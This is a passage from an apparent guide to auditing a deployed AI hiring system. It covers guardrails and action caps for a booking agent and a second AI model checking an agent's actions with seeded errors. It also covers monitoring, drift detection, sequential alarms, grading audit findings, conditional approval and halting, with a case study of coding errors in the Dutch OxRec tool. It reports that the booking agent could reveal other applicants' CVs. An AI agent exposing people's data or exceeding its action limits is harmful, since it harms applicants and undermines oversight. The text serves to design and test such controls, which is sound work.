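The booking agent could change hundreds of calendar entries before a recruiter had read the first. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to oversee agents in real time when several interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. Giving people a log to read isn't enough, since participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* missed small but important errors when they checked a detailed list of an agent's steps.

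For such an agent, the auditor looks for limits that work without anyone watching:

- a hold on actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling an interview, until a recruiter approves them
- a cap on the number of actions, such as 20 calendar changes an hour
- an automatic pause after unusual activity, such as five failed bookings in a row
- a way to restore the calendar to an earlier state

The cap also limits how much can go wrong before a person steps in. If a recruiter checks the calendar every two hours, the agent can make at most 40 bad changes between checks. The auditor can test the cap by telling the agent to move 100 interviews in a test calendar. The 21st change within the hour should fail, and the agent should be unable to raise the cap itself.

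The employer could also have a second AI model check each action before it takes effect, and auditors can test this reviewer with seeded errors too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in company briefs drafted by AI and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check them against the companies' accounts. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. The auditor should therefore test an automated reviewer with the number of lookups it gets in daily use, since an employer might later reduce that number to save money.

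## Checking monitoring and day-to-day operation

An audit covers a few months of a hiring system's life, and the employer has to notice problems the rest of the time. The auditor therefore checks whether the people running the system would find out if it went wrong, and whether they could respond.

Few organisations have a settled way of monitoring deployed AI systems. Practitioners at the workshops behind NIST's 2026 report told Rao and colleagues that they lacked monitoring standards, reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and agreed thresholds for taking action. Some didn't know the plan for responding when a monitor found an anomaly. The report doesn't measure how common these problems are, so an auditor can use it to decide what to check but not to estimate how likely each problem is.

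### Logs that allow a reconstruction

To reconstruct an incident, the auditor needs the order of events as well as the model version. Rao and colleagues describe how hard it is to combine logs when a system's parts run in different places. The hiring system has logs in four places: the employer's online form, the software company's scoring server, the outside language model that summarizes CVs, and the employer's email system.

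Suppose the auditor picks an applicant rejected on 3 September and tries to put the events in order. The form records local time and the server records universal time, but that difference is easy to correct. However, the language model's developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the software company never stored the condensed CV, so nobody can establish what text the hiring model scored. The software company should store each condensed CV itself, and one application number should appear in all four logs.

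Each company also has to keep its logs for as long as an applicant can bring a claim. Those logs contain personal data, and Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and promises to customers can prevent companies from sharing them. The auditor checks who can read the logs and how long the company keeps them.

### Alerts, incidents and complaints

The employer's dashboard sends an alert when the share of applicants selected in a day falls outside 15% to 25%. With about 330 applications a day, chance alone would cause an alert roughly every six weeks. Last quarter the dashboard sent 11 alerts, compared with about two expected by chance. All 11 went to the mailbox of an analyst who had left in June.

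Every alert needs a named recipient, a deputy and a first step. The auditor can test the repaired arrangement by triggering a harmless alert on a Saturday and timing how long someone takes to start investigating.

The auditor checks the employer's incident record against incidents known from other evidence. Tracing the decisions revealed two incidents in August: the four days of missing version labels and the use of trial version 4b. The record includes neither. Repair tickets and support emails reveal six more, and the record includes two of them. Because it includes only two of the eight known incidents, the record can't support a claim that incidents are rare.

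Staff may have left them out in good faith. Rao and colleagues found confusion about what counts as an AI incident and whether to report odd model behaviour the same way as a security weakness. The employer could define an incident as any event that changed, or could have changed, an applicant's outcome. Each entry should state when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, whom it affected and how staff confirmed the repair.

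A small number of complaints is weak evidence that applicants are being treated well. Rejected applicants may not know that a model scored them, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people may not report problems when reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. The auditor submits a test complaint and follows it through the system, then reads the real complaints together. Suppose 14 people complained last quarter, and 5 of them had worked part-time. A recruiter reread each application separately, invited two of the applicants to interview and closed the cases. Nobody compared the complaints, although the pattern could have helped the software company find its mistake in counting part-time experience.

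### Rollback, backup and suppliers' changes

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one fails. The auditor asks the software company to rehearse it on a test copy by switching from version 4 to version 3 and scoring 200 stored applications. The switch takes ten minutes, but version 3 gives every nurse a low score because it relies on a field for professional qualifications that the new form omits. The company had kept the old model but not a version of the form that worked with it.

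Even a successful rollback does not change past decisions, so the employer also needs to list everyone the faulty version scored and decide whose applications to reread.

If no version is safe to use, recruiters have to screen the applications themselves. At three minutes each, 10,000 applications would take 500 hours a month, the work of at least three full-time recruiters. The auditor asks who they would be, then has them screen one day's applications by hand, which should take about 17 hours in total. This rehearsal can expose simple obstacles, such as when recruiters can open applications only through the software company's website.

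Practitioners told Rao and colleagues they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to check new features before using them. For the hiring system, the auditor compares the software company's list of changes with the notices the employer received. The list contains nine changes in six months, but the employer received five notices, two of them after the change had taken effect. One of the four unannounced changes replaced the language model that summarises CVs. The contract should require enough notice for the employer to test each new version on its stored applications before it takes effect, and the auditor should check that somebody runs this test.

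### Changes in inputs and changes in the right answer

Some problems develop without anybody changing the software. Let *X* be an application and *Y* the right answer, qualified or not. Input drift is a change in *P*(*X*), the mix of applications, as when more people write their CVs with AI assistants. The other kind of drift is a change in *P*(*Y* | *X*), the chance that a given application deserves an interview. If the employer starts requiring night shifts, an applicant who can work only during the day may no longer be qualified, even if their application is unchanged.

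A monitor that checks only inputs can't detect the second kind, because the applications may look the same as before. It can also raise alarms about harmless changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested a model trained on unaltered ones. Shifting a digit's position looked like the mildest alteration to a person, but it reduced the model's accuracy the most. They argue that a monitor should raise an alarm when errors rise, but not when a change is harmless.

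The same applies to faults in the data supply. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a short delay in updating one input may do much more damage than losing a whole group of data columns.

#### What to monitor when outcomes arrive late

Measuring a model's errors requires knowing the correct answers, which may come too late to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model whose performance declined, with an alarm set to sound when precision fell by more than 5%. When correct answers were available immediately, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never sounded during the simulation. Monitoring 22 inputs instead of errors produced occasional alerts even before any drift, and the alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift.

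The employer can combine early signals with later and better ones.

| Signal | Available | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fields, length and language of CVs | The same day | A broken form or a change in who applies | Whether decisions have become worse |
| Scores, including that of the last person selected | The same month | A change in how the model rates applicants | Whether the new scores are right |
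| Recruiters' rereading of a random sample | Within a week | Wrongful rejections | Mistakes that recruiters share with the model |
| Interview results | After a few weeks | Unqualified people whom the model selected | Everyone it rejected |
| First performance reviews | After about eight months | Whether new staff do the job well | Everyone it rejected |

The table doesn't include the monthly selection rate because it would reveal almost nothing about how well the model ranks applicants. The employer invites the 2,000 top-ranked applicants even if the ranking is bad.

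Rereading a random sample of applications gives the best early signal of whether wrongful rejections exceed the 5% limit. If recruiters reread 1,000 applications a month, they will find about 150 qualified applicants and can check whether the model rejected any of them. With two recruiters reading each application, this takes about 100 hours a month.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

Suppose the employer tests each week's sample against the limit at the 5% significance level. If the true rate is exactly 5%, each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year of 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, and the average number of false alarms is 2.6.

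Adding each week's cases to the earlier ones and testing the total doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary statistical bound designed to have a 10% error rate. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they calculated the bound once, but quickly exceeded 10% when they recalculated it as data arrived.

The employer could instead divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, testing at about 0.1% each time. That would control false alarms, but each week's evidence would have to be very strong on its own, and a moderate problem could continue for months.

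### An alarm that runs continuously

A sequential test is designed for checking after every case. Abraham Wald's version, according to *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026), arose during the Second World War from the US Navy's need for more efficient tests. For the hiring model, a case is a qualified applicant found in the random sample. The employer keeps a running number and follows four rules:

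1. Start at 1.
2. Multiply by 2 if the model wrongly rejected the applicant.
3. Multiply by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, if the model selected the applicant.
4. Raise the alarm if the number reaches 20.

Six wrongful rejections among the first 25 cases would bring the number to about 23 and trigger the alarm, but six spread evenly over the first 100 cases would leave it at about 0.4.

The multipliers compare two possible error rates, 10% and 5%. A wrongful rejection is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, and a correct decision is 0.90/0.95 times as likely. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies such tests to AI agents, describes this kind of ratio as the best choice for accumulating evidence quickly.

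#### Why false alarms are rare

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain tests of this kind through a gambler who bets against the system. The running number is the gambler's money. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1

The bet is fair, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. At a lower error rate, the average multiplier is below 1, so the gambler loses money on average.

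Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the chance of ever getting there were more than 5%, the gambler would end up with more than the starting stake on average, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. No strategy can achieve that with fair or unfavourable bets and no borrowing. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the employer keeps checking. Ville's inequality generalises this result. For any such process starting at 1, the chance of ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*.

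#### How long a real problem takes to detect

If the true rate rises to 10%, the logarithm of the number grows on average by

0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

per case. Reaching 20 requires growth of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and 3.00 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 145. The last doubling usually takes the number somewhat past 20, so the average is slightly higher, roughly 150 cases. That is about a month of sampling, during which the model would wrongly reject about 150 of all 1,500 qualified applicants. Individual runs vary widely, and some would take more than twice as long.

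| True rate of wrongful rejection | Behaviour of the alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | At most a 5% chance that it ever sounds |
| 7% | It may never sound |
| 8% | It sounds after more than 500 cases on average |
| 10% | It sounds after roughly 150 cases on average |
| 20% | It sounds after about 35 cases on average |

The second row shows a serious limitation. When the true rate is between 5% and about 7.2%, the model is breaking the limit, but correct decisions shrink the number faster than wrongful rejections increase it. The employer could design the test around 7%, with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.93/0.95. It would then detect a true rate of 7% after about 800 cases on average, which would take more than five months. With either test, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model meets the limit, so the employer still needs periodic audits with confidence intervals.

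#### What the guarantee assumes

The cases don't have to be independent. The chance of a wrongful rejection must be at most 5% for each new case, given everything that happened before. If a fault pushes the rate to 30% for a day, the alarm may sound even though the quarter's average is below 5%. This is an advantage for an employer that wants to know about such faults.

Recruiters have to choose cases at random and count every one. If they add applications that people complained about, the sample will contain too many wrongful rejections. Late answers can enter the calculation when they arrive, as long as answers showing wrongful rejections don't arrive sooner than those showing correct decisions. The employer must set the multipliers and the alarm level before seeing the data.

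The recruiters' judgements must also be correct. If the model's true error rate is 4% but recruiters mistakenly call enough rejected applicants qualified to bring the measured rate to 6%, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

### Detecting drift after a long good period

The simple alarm responds slowly if the model works well for months before it fails. If the true rate is 4% for the first 1,000 cases, the running number will typically fall to about 3 in 100 billion. If the rate then rises to 10%, the number will take about 1,300 more cases, or nearly nine months, to reach 20.

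Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the employer starts new tests as time passes, keeps the old ones running, and raises the alarm when any of them does. If the employer starts one each month, it would typically detect the rise to 10% within about two months. This weakens the guarantee, because each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm would be at least about 20 months if the model stayed at the limit.

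Their main method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. It calculates a lower bound on that average that stays valid however often someone checks it, and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds an agreed limit. The method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what error rate a failing model will have. But because the average includes earlier months when the model did well, it can hide a recent rise in errors.

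#### Making a few right answers go further

Monitoring can also use an automated grader, with its error rate corrected against a sample that recruiters have checked. For example, the grader might flag errors in 7% of 2,000 cases. If it flags 6% in a random sample of 200 where recruiters find 5%, its rate in the sample is one percentage point too high. Subtracting that point from 7% gives a corrected estimate of 6%.

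Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a continuous alarm on this principle in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In an image-recognition test, the right answer was known for 1 of the 16 cases at each step. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their alarm sounded at about step 760, compared with 800 for one that used only the cases with known answers. An alarm that used no known answers didn't sound during the test. The improvement is useful but modest, and the default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the employer's 5%.

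Some monitoring methods need no right answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes one that monitors changes in a model's errors rather than in its inputs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the model that are hard to verify. The employer can obtain some right answers within a week, so it has little reason to rely on those assumptions.

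### Monitoring differences between groups

A review cited by Jönsson and colleagues found that most monitoring covers technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, and much less of it covers fairness and privacy. Chugg and colleagues extend the betting test to differences between groups. For the hiring model, the employer could pair each qualified woman in the sample with a qualified man. It would multiply the running number by 1.5 if the model wrongly rejected only the woman, by 0.5 if it wrongly rejected only the man, and by 1 otherwise. If the two error rates are equal, the average multiplier is 1. A second test swaps the 1.5 and 0.5, in case the model wrongly rejects men more often. Each test raises an alarm when its running number reaches 40 instead of 20, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

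If the model wrongly rejects 8% of qualified women and 2% of qualified men, the alarm would take about 200 pairs on average to go off. That is about four months, because the monthly sample contains only about 50 qualified women. If the employer tolerates a gap of two percentage points, the wait roughly doubles. Chugg and colleagues show that the waiting time depends mainly on 1/(Δ − *ε*)², where Δ is the true gap and *ε* the tolerated one, so halving the difference between them makes the wait about four times as long. Their method also adjusts the size of each bet to earlier results, so nobody has to choose the 1.5 and 0.5 in advance.

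An experiment on census data replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test kept false alarms within the chosen limit, while ordinary tests repeated without correction produced far too many.

When a gap is close to the tolerated level, even thousands of cases may not show whether it exceeds that level. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested models that predict income, tolerating a gap of five percentage points between men and women. Their test detected a 17-point gap in selection rates after about 200 decisions on average, but needed around 2,400 for gaps of about 9 points. For gaps of about 8 points among people who deserved selection, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive, although each could use more than 3,000 decisions. The thresholds for raising an alarm are also working values without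 an exact guarantee. An employer that monitors a gap should therefore decide in advance how many cases it will check and what restriction will apply if the test is still inconclusive.

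## Turning findings into a verdict

By the end of the fieldwork, the auditor of the hiring model has a long list of findings, including a booking agent that sent out another applicant's CV and alerts that nobody read. The agreed conditions determine the consequences of some findings. The auditor has to judge how serious the others are, then combine all of them into one verdict.

### Grading each finding

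A finding's grade depends on how badly the problem could hurt one person (severity), how many people it could affect (reach), whether anyone could undo the harm (reversibility) and how sure the auditor is (confidence). In this example, a critical finding requires action the same day, a major one requires a restriction until somebody fixes it, and a minor one gets a repair date.

| Finding | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Confidence | Grade |
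|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booking agent can reveal other people's CVs | High | Possibly every applicant on file | None | High | Critical |
| The model undercounts part-time experience | High, since it can cost an interview | About 7% of applications | Good for a few days, poor after three months | High | Major |
| The model selects fewer women than men | High | Up to half of all applicants | Good for a few days, poor after three months | Low | Major until further tests |
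| Somebody changed the selection setting without approval | Low so far | 3 of 24 changes | Good for the setting, poor for rejections already sent | High | Minor |

If auditors multiply severity by confidence to get a single risk score, findings that need different responses can get the same score. A finding with a severity of 5 out of 5 and 20% confidence would score 1, the same as a trivial fault that the auditor is certain about. The uncertain finding needs more tests and some protection in the meantime, while the trivial one needs only a repair.

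ERA's *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, gives the ISO rule that several minor failures on the same issue can also count as a major one, because together they can reveal a systemic failure. In the hiring example, the unread alerts, the incomplete incident record and the software company's unannounced changes might each be minor, but together they are a major finding because they show that the employer could easily miss a serious fault.

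Certification bodies use "major" and "minor" differently, because they grade the effect on an organisation's management system. In LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a major nonconformity is a missing or failed part of the management system, or evidence that raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can meet its objectives or legal duties. A minor one is a weakness that hasn't significantly affected the management system's capability. An auditor using only this scale could give a low grade to a fault that denied 60 people an interview, if the company's procedures were otherwise sound.

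The scale is also hard to apply when a control has failed but nobody can show an effect. In a question sent to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, the submitter argued that such failures should be graded as major. The failed halt drill should be graded this way because, although the delay hasn't harmed anyone yet, the stop function needs to be working before an emergency starts.

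### Combining the domains

The simplest way to combine domains is to average their scores. Suppose two models each get a score out of 100 in five domains, and the pass mark is an average of 70.

| Domain | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and data | 90 | 75 |
| Performance and bias | 80 | 70 |
| Security | 90 | 75 |
| Human control | 20 | 80 |
| Monitoring and day-to-day operation | 85 | 65 |
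| Average | 73 | 73 |

Both models pass, although people have almost no control over the first. Doubling the weight of human control would lower its average to 64, but perfect scores in the other four domains would raise it to 73. Good security doesn't help an applicant whose wrongful rejection nobody can reverse, so a high security score shouldn't offset a low score for human control.

If the audit required a score of at least 60 in every domain, the first model would fail and the second would pass. But a domain score is itself an average. Suppose the second model scored 80 for human control because it met four of five equally weighted criteria, but failed the one requiring that an operator can halt it. It would still pass the domain minimum. If that criterion were mandatory, the model would fail regardless of its other results.

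*A Framework for Assurance Audits* requires a system to satisfy all the criteria jointly. If every criterion is mandatory, nearly every system may fail, and the verdict would no longer distinguish between them. It seems better to make a few criteria mandatory, set a minimum for each domain, and publish the individual results without an overall average.

#### Evidence from the Digital Services Act

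The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* requires the auditor to reach a conclusion on each obligation. The conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "negative" if it didn't, and "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations negative.

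*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) compared the first two rounds of audits. In the second, 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. Yet 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, one received a positive opinion and one received a positive opinion with comments.

The strict rule also hides information, because a platform gets the same overall opinion whether it failed one obligation or many. The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, but the number of platforms with negative conclusions barely changed, from 18 to 19. According to KPMG, 43% of the second-round reports had a negative conclusion on the same requirement, for timely notices that tell people how to contest a decision. A YouTube audit report that Google (2024) published included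 the grade "Partial compliance (negative – except for)", which suggests that the official categories were too coarse.

The regulation allows for small errors. Before testing, the auditor sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which deviations would reasonably affect the conclusion. An auditor of the hiring model could use one for late incident reports, but not for traceability, because the parties agreed to allow no exceptions there.

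None of these opinions takes a platform offline. Enforcement is up to the Commission, which in December 2025 fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges.

### Outcomes in certification schemes

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage AI, so its certificates cover the management system, not a particular model. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, sets out how certification bodies must treat failures. Before granting a certificate, they must verify that the organisation has corrected every major nonconformity, but they need only accept a plan for correcting minor ones. If they can't verify the major corrections within six months, they must repeat the main audit.

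When LRQA finds a major nonconformity after certification, it normally returns within three months, as the first step towards suspension. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* distinguishes temporary suspension from permanent withdrawal. DNV can also issue a warning or remove the failing part of the organisation from the certificate. Under the NABCB rules, a suspension lasts no longer than six months in most cases, and an organisation that hasn't resolved the problem by then loses some or all of its certification.

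A suspended certificate doesn't oblige anyone to switch off a model. If the software company's certificate were suspended, the employer could keep using the model to reject 8,000 people a month unless a contract or law prevented it. An audit of a deployed system therefore needs a verdict on the use of the system itself.

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023), from a non-profit that writes audit criteria, has a simpler scheme. An organisation either complies with a criterion or doesn't, and the audit ends in a 12-month certificate or a letter of non-compliance. An organisation has to do what a "shall" criterion requires, but it can satisfy a "should" criterion by documenting why it accepted the risk of not following it, and a "may" criterion by documenting its choice. This flexibility is reasonable when the organisation bears the risk, but documentation doesn't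 protect job applicants when they bear it, so the criteria that matter most to them should be "shall" criteria.

#### Alsayed's readiness classes

Alsayed, who works at an AI assurance company, proposes classifying systems by whether and how they can be used: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance or blocked. Each class comes with an action, and a system can change class after a repair. This scheme is closer to what a deployer needs than a certificate is.

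Alsayed combines four measures into a weighted average: disagreement between fairness metrics, the gap between groups in false positives, the gap in false negatives, and sensitivity to the decision threshold. The evidence for the method is weak. Alsayed tested it on three versions of a face-recognition model, using one dataset, and discussed healthcare without testing the method there.

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in false negatives between groups | Score | Class |
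|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 69 points | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced training batches | 79.9% | 42 points | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Different training objective | 75.1% | 70 points | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

The third version was less accurate than the original and had a slightly larger gap in false negatives, but it fell into a milder class. The second scored 0.71 despite a gap of 42 percentage points, which again shows that an average can hide a large disparity. Alsayed gives neither the weights nor the cutoff scores for the classes, and no single set of weights produces all three scores from the published measurements. An auditor could borrow the idea of tying classes to actions, but could not reuse the score.

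### When evidence is missing

An auditor shouldn't drop undetermined criteria from the total. If a system meets six of ten criteria and the other four are undetermined, it has met 100% of the criteria the auditor could assess but only 60% of all ten. In Digital Services Act audits, an auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why, and Gjorgjiev and colleagues chart "unable to conclude" as a separate category.

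If the auditor can't determine whether a system meets a mandatory criterion, the system should not get full approval. It should be restricted if the restriction would protect people even if the worst plausible answer were true, and halted otherwise. When the model's accuracy is unknown, having a recruiter review each rejection offers some protection. But that review doesn't protect applicants' privacy, so if the auditor can't establish whether the outside language model's developer keeps their CVs, the employer should stop sending them until it has an answer.

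The report should also name who holds the missing evidence and set a date for producing it. Otherwise a company might prefer an undetermined result to a failure and have no reason to cooperate.

### When the auditor and the operator disagree

Suppose the software company objects that 4 of the 40 applicants counted as wrongly rejected were in fact unqualified. That would leave 36 errors, few enough for the model to meet the 5% condition. The company may be right, since recruiters make mistakes. But if the auditor rechecks only those 40 applications, the number of errors can fall but not rise. A fair recheck would also cover rejected applicants whom the recruiters had called unqualified, and the people doing it shouldn't know the model's decision or the first recruiters' opinion.

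If the company argues instead that the 5% limit is too strict, the auditor records the objection for the next audit.

Under the NABCB rules, the audit team discusses each nonconformity with the organisation to check that the evidence is accurate, and refers unresolved disagreements to the certification body. Different people must conduct the audit, decide on certification and handle appeals. The Digital Services Act rules require the platform and the auditor to agree in writing on a procedure for disputes and to attach the agreement to the report.

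The employer should keep any restriction in place during a dispute. If an objection were enough to lift it, the company could object to everything, and the delay would harm applicants.

### When stopping would cause harm

Halting a system can be worse for people than restricting it. The hiring model wrongly rejects about 60 qualified applicants a month, and the recruiters' old process would reject about 90. With the improved review, about 15 would still be wrongly rejected, or between 8 and 24 depending on how many errors the recruiters catch. On these estimates, restricting the model is better for qualified applicants than leaving it alone or returning to the old process.

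Comparing the harm of running a system with the harm of stopping it would be especially urgent for a hospital that relied on a model to warn of sepsis and had no other alarm. If the model missed more cases in one group of patients, switching it off overnight could leave every patient worse off. The hospital might instead keep the warnings, add manual checks for the affected group and prepare a replacement.

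Operators of almost any system can argue that stopping it would do more harm than letting it run, and the American federal rule allows waivers on similar grounds. An auditor should therefore ask for an estimate of the harm from each option, and for proof that the operator has considered halting only the faulty function. Any permission to continue also needs an end date.

### What a conditional approval must contain

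A conditional approval is a restriction with a deadline. It differs from "positive with comments", which means the platform already complies. ForHumanity's warning to a certified organisation includes some of the details a conditional approval needs, namely the date, the time allowed for repair and the expected remedy. DNV's suspension notice adds the reason and the right to appeal, normally within 21 days.

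The approval must also state which uses may continue, what protects people in the meantime, how the auditor will test the repair and what happens if the test fails. Certification bodies can accept a repair plan for a minor nonconformity because they will visit again, but a major failure in a system that affects people every day needs a successful retest before the restriction is lifted.

The auditor should specify the test and leave the design of the repair to the companies. The NABCB rules forbid auditors from recommending specific solutions, while Digital Services Act auditors may recommend specific measures. The stricter rule is safer for the hiring model because an auditor who designed the repair would later judge their own work.

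### The verdict on the hiring model

The parties agreed on four conditions before the audit and added two during it.

| Condition | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants | 4.0%, with an interval from 3.0% to 5.4% | Restrict |
| The impact ratio is at least 0.80 | 0.75, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.05 | Restrict |
| The employer can trace every decision to a model version | 1,700 of 30,000 decisions lacked a valid version label | Restrict |
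| An operator can halt the model within 15 minutes | 40 minutes | Restrict |
| Recruiters catch more than half of seeded errors (added) | 75%, with an interval from 60% to 86% | Met at the second trial |
| The employer closes any route to sensitive data on the day a tester proves it (added) | The employer removed the booking agent's access to the recruiter's account that day | Met |

The verdict is a restriction, because no result requires a halt but four rule out full approval. The report lists the criteria about the outside language model's training data as undetermined. This doesn't change the verdict, because none of the six conditions depends on them.

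| Part of the verdict | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Version 4 may rank job applications, but nobody may use its scores for promotions |
| Protection | A recruiter reads every application the model would reject, without seeing the score, before any rejection goes out |
| Check on the protection | The auditor keeps seeding errors, and the email system blocks unapproved rejections |
| Person responsible | The head of recruitment, or the named deputy |
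| Deadline | The companies fix the failures and pass the retests within 30 days |
| Consequence | If they don't, the employer halts the model on day 30 without a further decision |
| Earlier halt | The employer halts the model at once if the review stops working or an unapproved rejection goes out |

Two of the retests are simple. A query must find a valid version label on every decision since the repair, and an operator must halt the model within 15 minutes during a drill at night or on a weekend.

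The other two take more work. Correcting the mistake about part-time experience will change the scores, so the repaired model is a new version and the old error rate no longer applies to it. The auditor needs a new sample of 1,000 qualified applicants, and the model passes if it wrongly rejects at most 36 of them. A model with a true error rate of 3% would pass nearly 90% of the time, but one with a rate of 4%, which is still within the limit, would pass only about 30% of the time. The software company can reduce the risk of failing with a model that meets the limit by paying for a larger sample, as long as the parties fix the size before the retest.

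To measure the impact ratio, the employer asks all new applicants to state their sex on a separate form. If the repaired model selected 20% of men and 20% of women, about 620 replies from each sex would put the ratio's whole confidence interval above 0.80. If the true ratio were 0.90, that would take about 2,400 replies from each.

An inconclusive retest counts as a failure, because otherwise the companies could keep the restriction going indefinitely by testing too few people. The employer could halt the model without returning to its old screening process, which protected applicants less well than the restriction does. By day 30 the recruiters will already be reading 8,000 applications a month under the improved procedure, and reading the other 2,000 would add about 100 hours.

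## Halting and restarting a system

The restriction on the hiring model expires on day 30. Suppose the software company has corrected the mistake about part-time experience by then, but the repaired version wrongly rejects 44 of 1,000 qualified applicants in the retest, and the pass mark is at most 36. The employer then has to halt version 4 and can't replace it with the repaired version. Switching the model off takes minutes, but dealing with the applicants it has already scored takes much longer.

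| Step | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Decide | The head of recruitment halts the model on day 30, as the verdict requires |
| Switch off | An operator stops the scoring, confirms it with a test application and cuts off every other department |
| Keep the evidence | Both companies copy the model file, settings and logs before anyone starts a repair |
| Replace the system | Recruiters read all 10,000 applications a month |
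| Handle pending cases | Recruiters decide on applicants who have a score but no reply, without seeing the score |
| Review past cases | The employer finds the rejections that a known fault could have caused and rereads them |
| Tell people | The employer informs recruiters, the software company, affected applicants and any authority the law names |
| Restart | A named manager approves a version that has passed the tests |

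Past cases are the easiest to neglect because nothing forces the employer to reopen them. The model undercounted experience in about 7% of the quarter's 30,000 applications, or 2,100. If it rejected 80% of those applicants, as it does applicants in general, recruiters have 1,680 applications to reread, which would take 84 hours. If a job has already been filled, the employer can invite the applicant to apply for the next one. Rereading all 24,000 rejections would take 1,200 hours, so a random sample of the rest is a sensible start. The software company should also warn its other customers, since version 4 makes the same mistake on their applications.

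The model should stay off until somebody decides to restart it. Even after a version passes its tests, the employer could run it in the background for a month, scoring applications while recruiters decide without using the scores, then use it for a tenth of applications before using it for all of them.

### OxRec and what it predicts

The Dutch probation service, which consists of three organisations, faced these steps in February 2026. It advises prosecutors, judges and prisons about people suspected or convicted of crimes, for example on whether treatment or a ban from a certain place would make another offence less likely. OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two years. It bases these estimates on 13 characteristics entered by a probation worker, including age, sex, income, drug misuse and a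 score for the person's neighbourhood. For any new offence, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For a violent offence, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) in February 2026, reports that the service used OxRec just over 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors worked from January to October 2025. They listed seven algorithms, then examined the four that estimate reoffending: OxRec and three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

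Their framework has six domains: human control, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, and governance. They read scientific studies, policies and training material, and interviewed managers, privacy officers, IT staff and five probation workers. They also read the source code and its change history. Policies and interviews alone would probably not have exposed the worst faults, because the published formula was correct and the faults were in the service's software.

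### Three mistakes in the software

The inspectorate found three coding mistakes, all present since the service began using OxRec in 2018:

- The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it put prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high.
- It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner.
- In the calculation for general reoffending, it used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the parameter for drug misuse, which put the risk of people who misuse drugs too low.

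The drug parameter looks like a trivial slip, but it can change a person's category. OxRec adds up a number for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. It is a Cox regression, and the standard form of that model is

*P* = 1 − *S*^exp(*x*)

where *x* is the person's total and *S* is the chance that somebody with a total of zero does not reoffend. The mistake lowers *x* by 0.059 for anyone who misuses drugs. A person whose risk should be 51% then gets about 49%, and moves from high to medium.

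The first two mistakes cancelled each other out for people with short prison terms. The software wrongly labelled them non-prisoners, but it had also swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it still applied the correct one. Correcting only the swap would have given this group the wrong formula for the first time, which is a good reason to check the whole program again after each repair.

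Calculating one prisoner's risk by hand from the published formula could have exposed the swap in 2018. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to catch it.

### What the simulations measured

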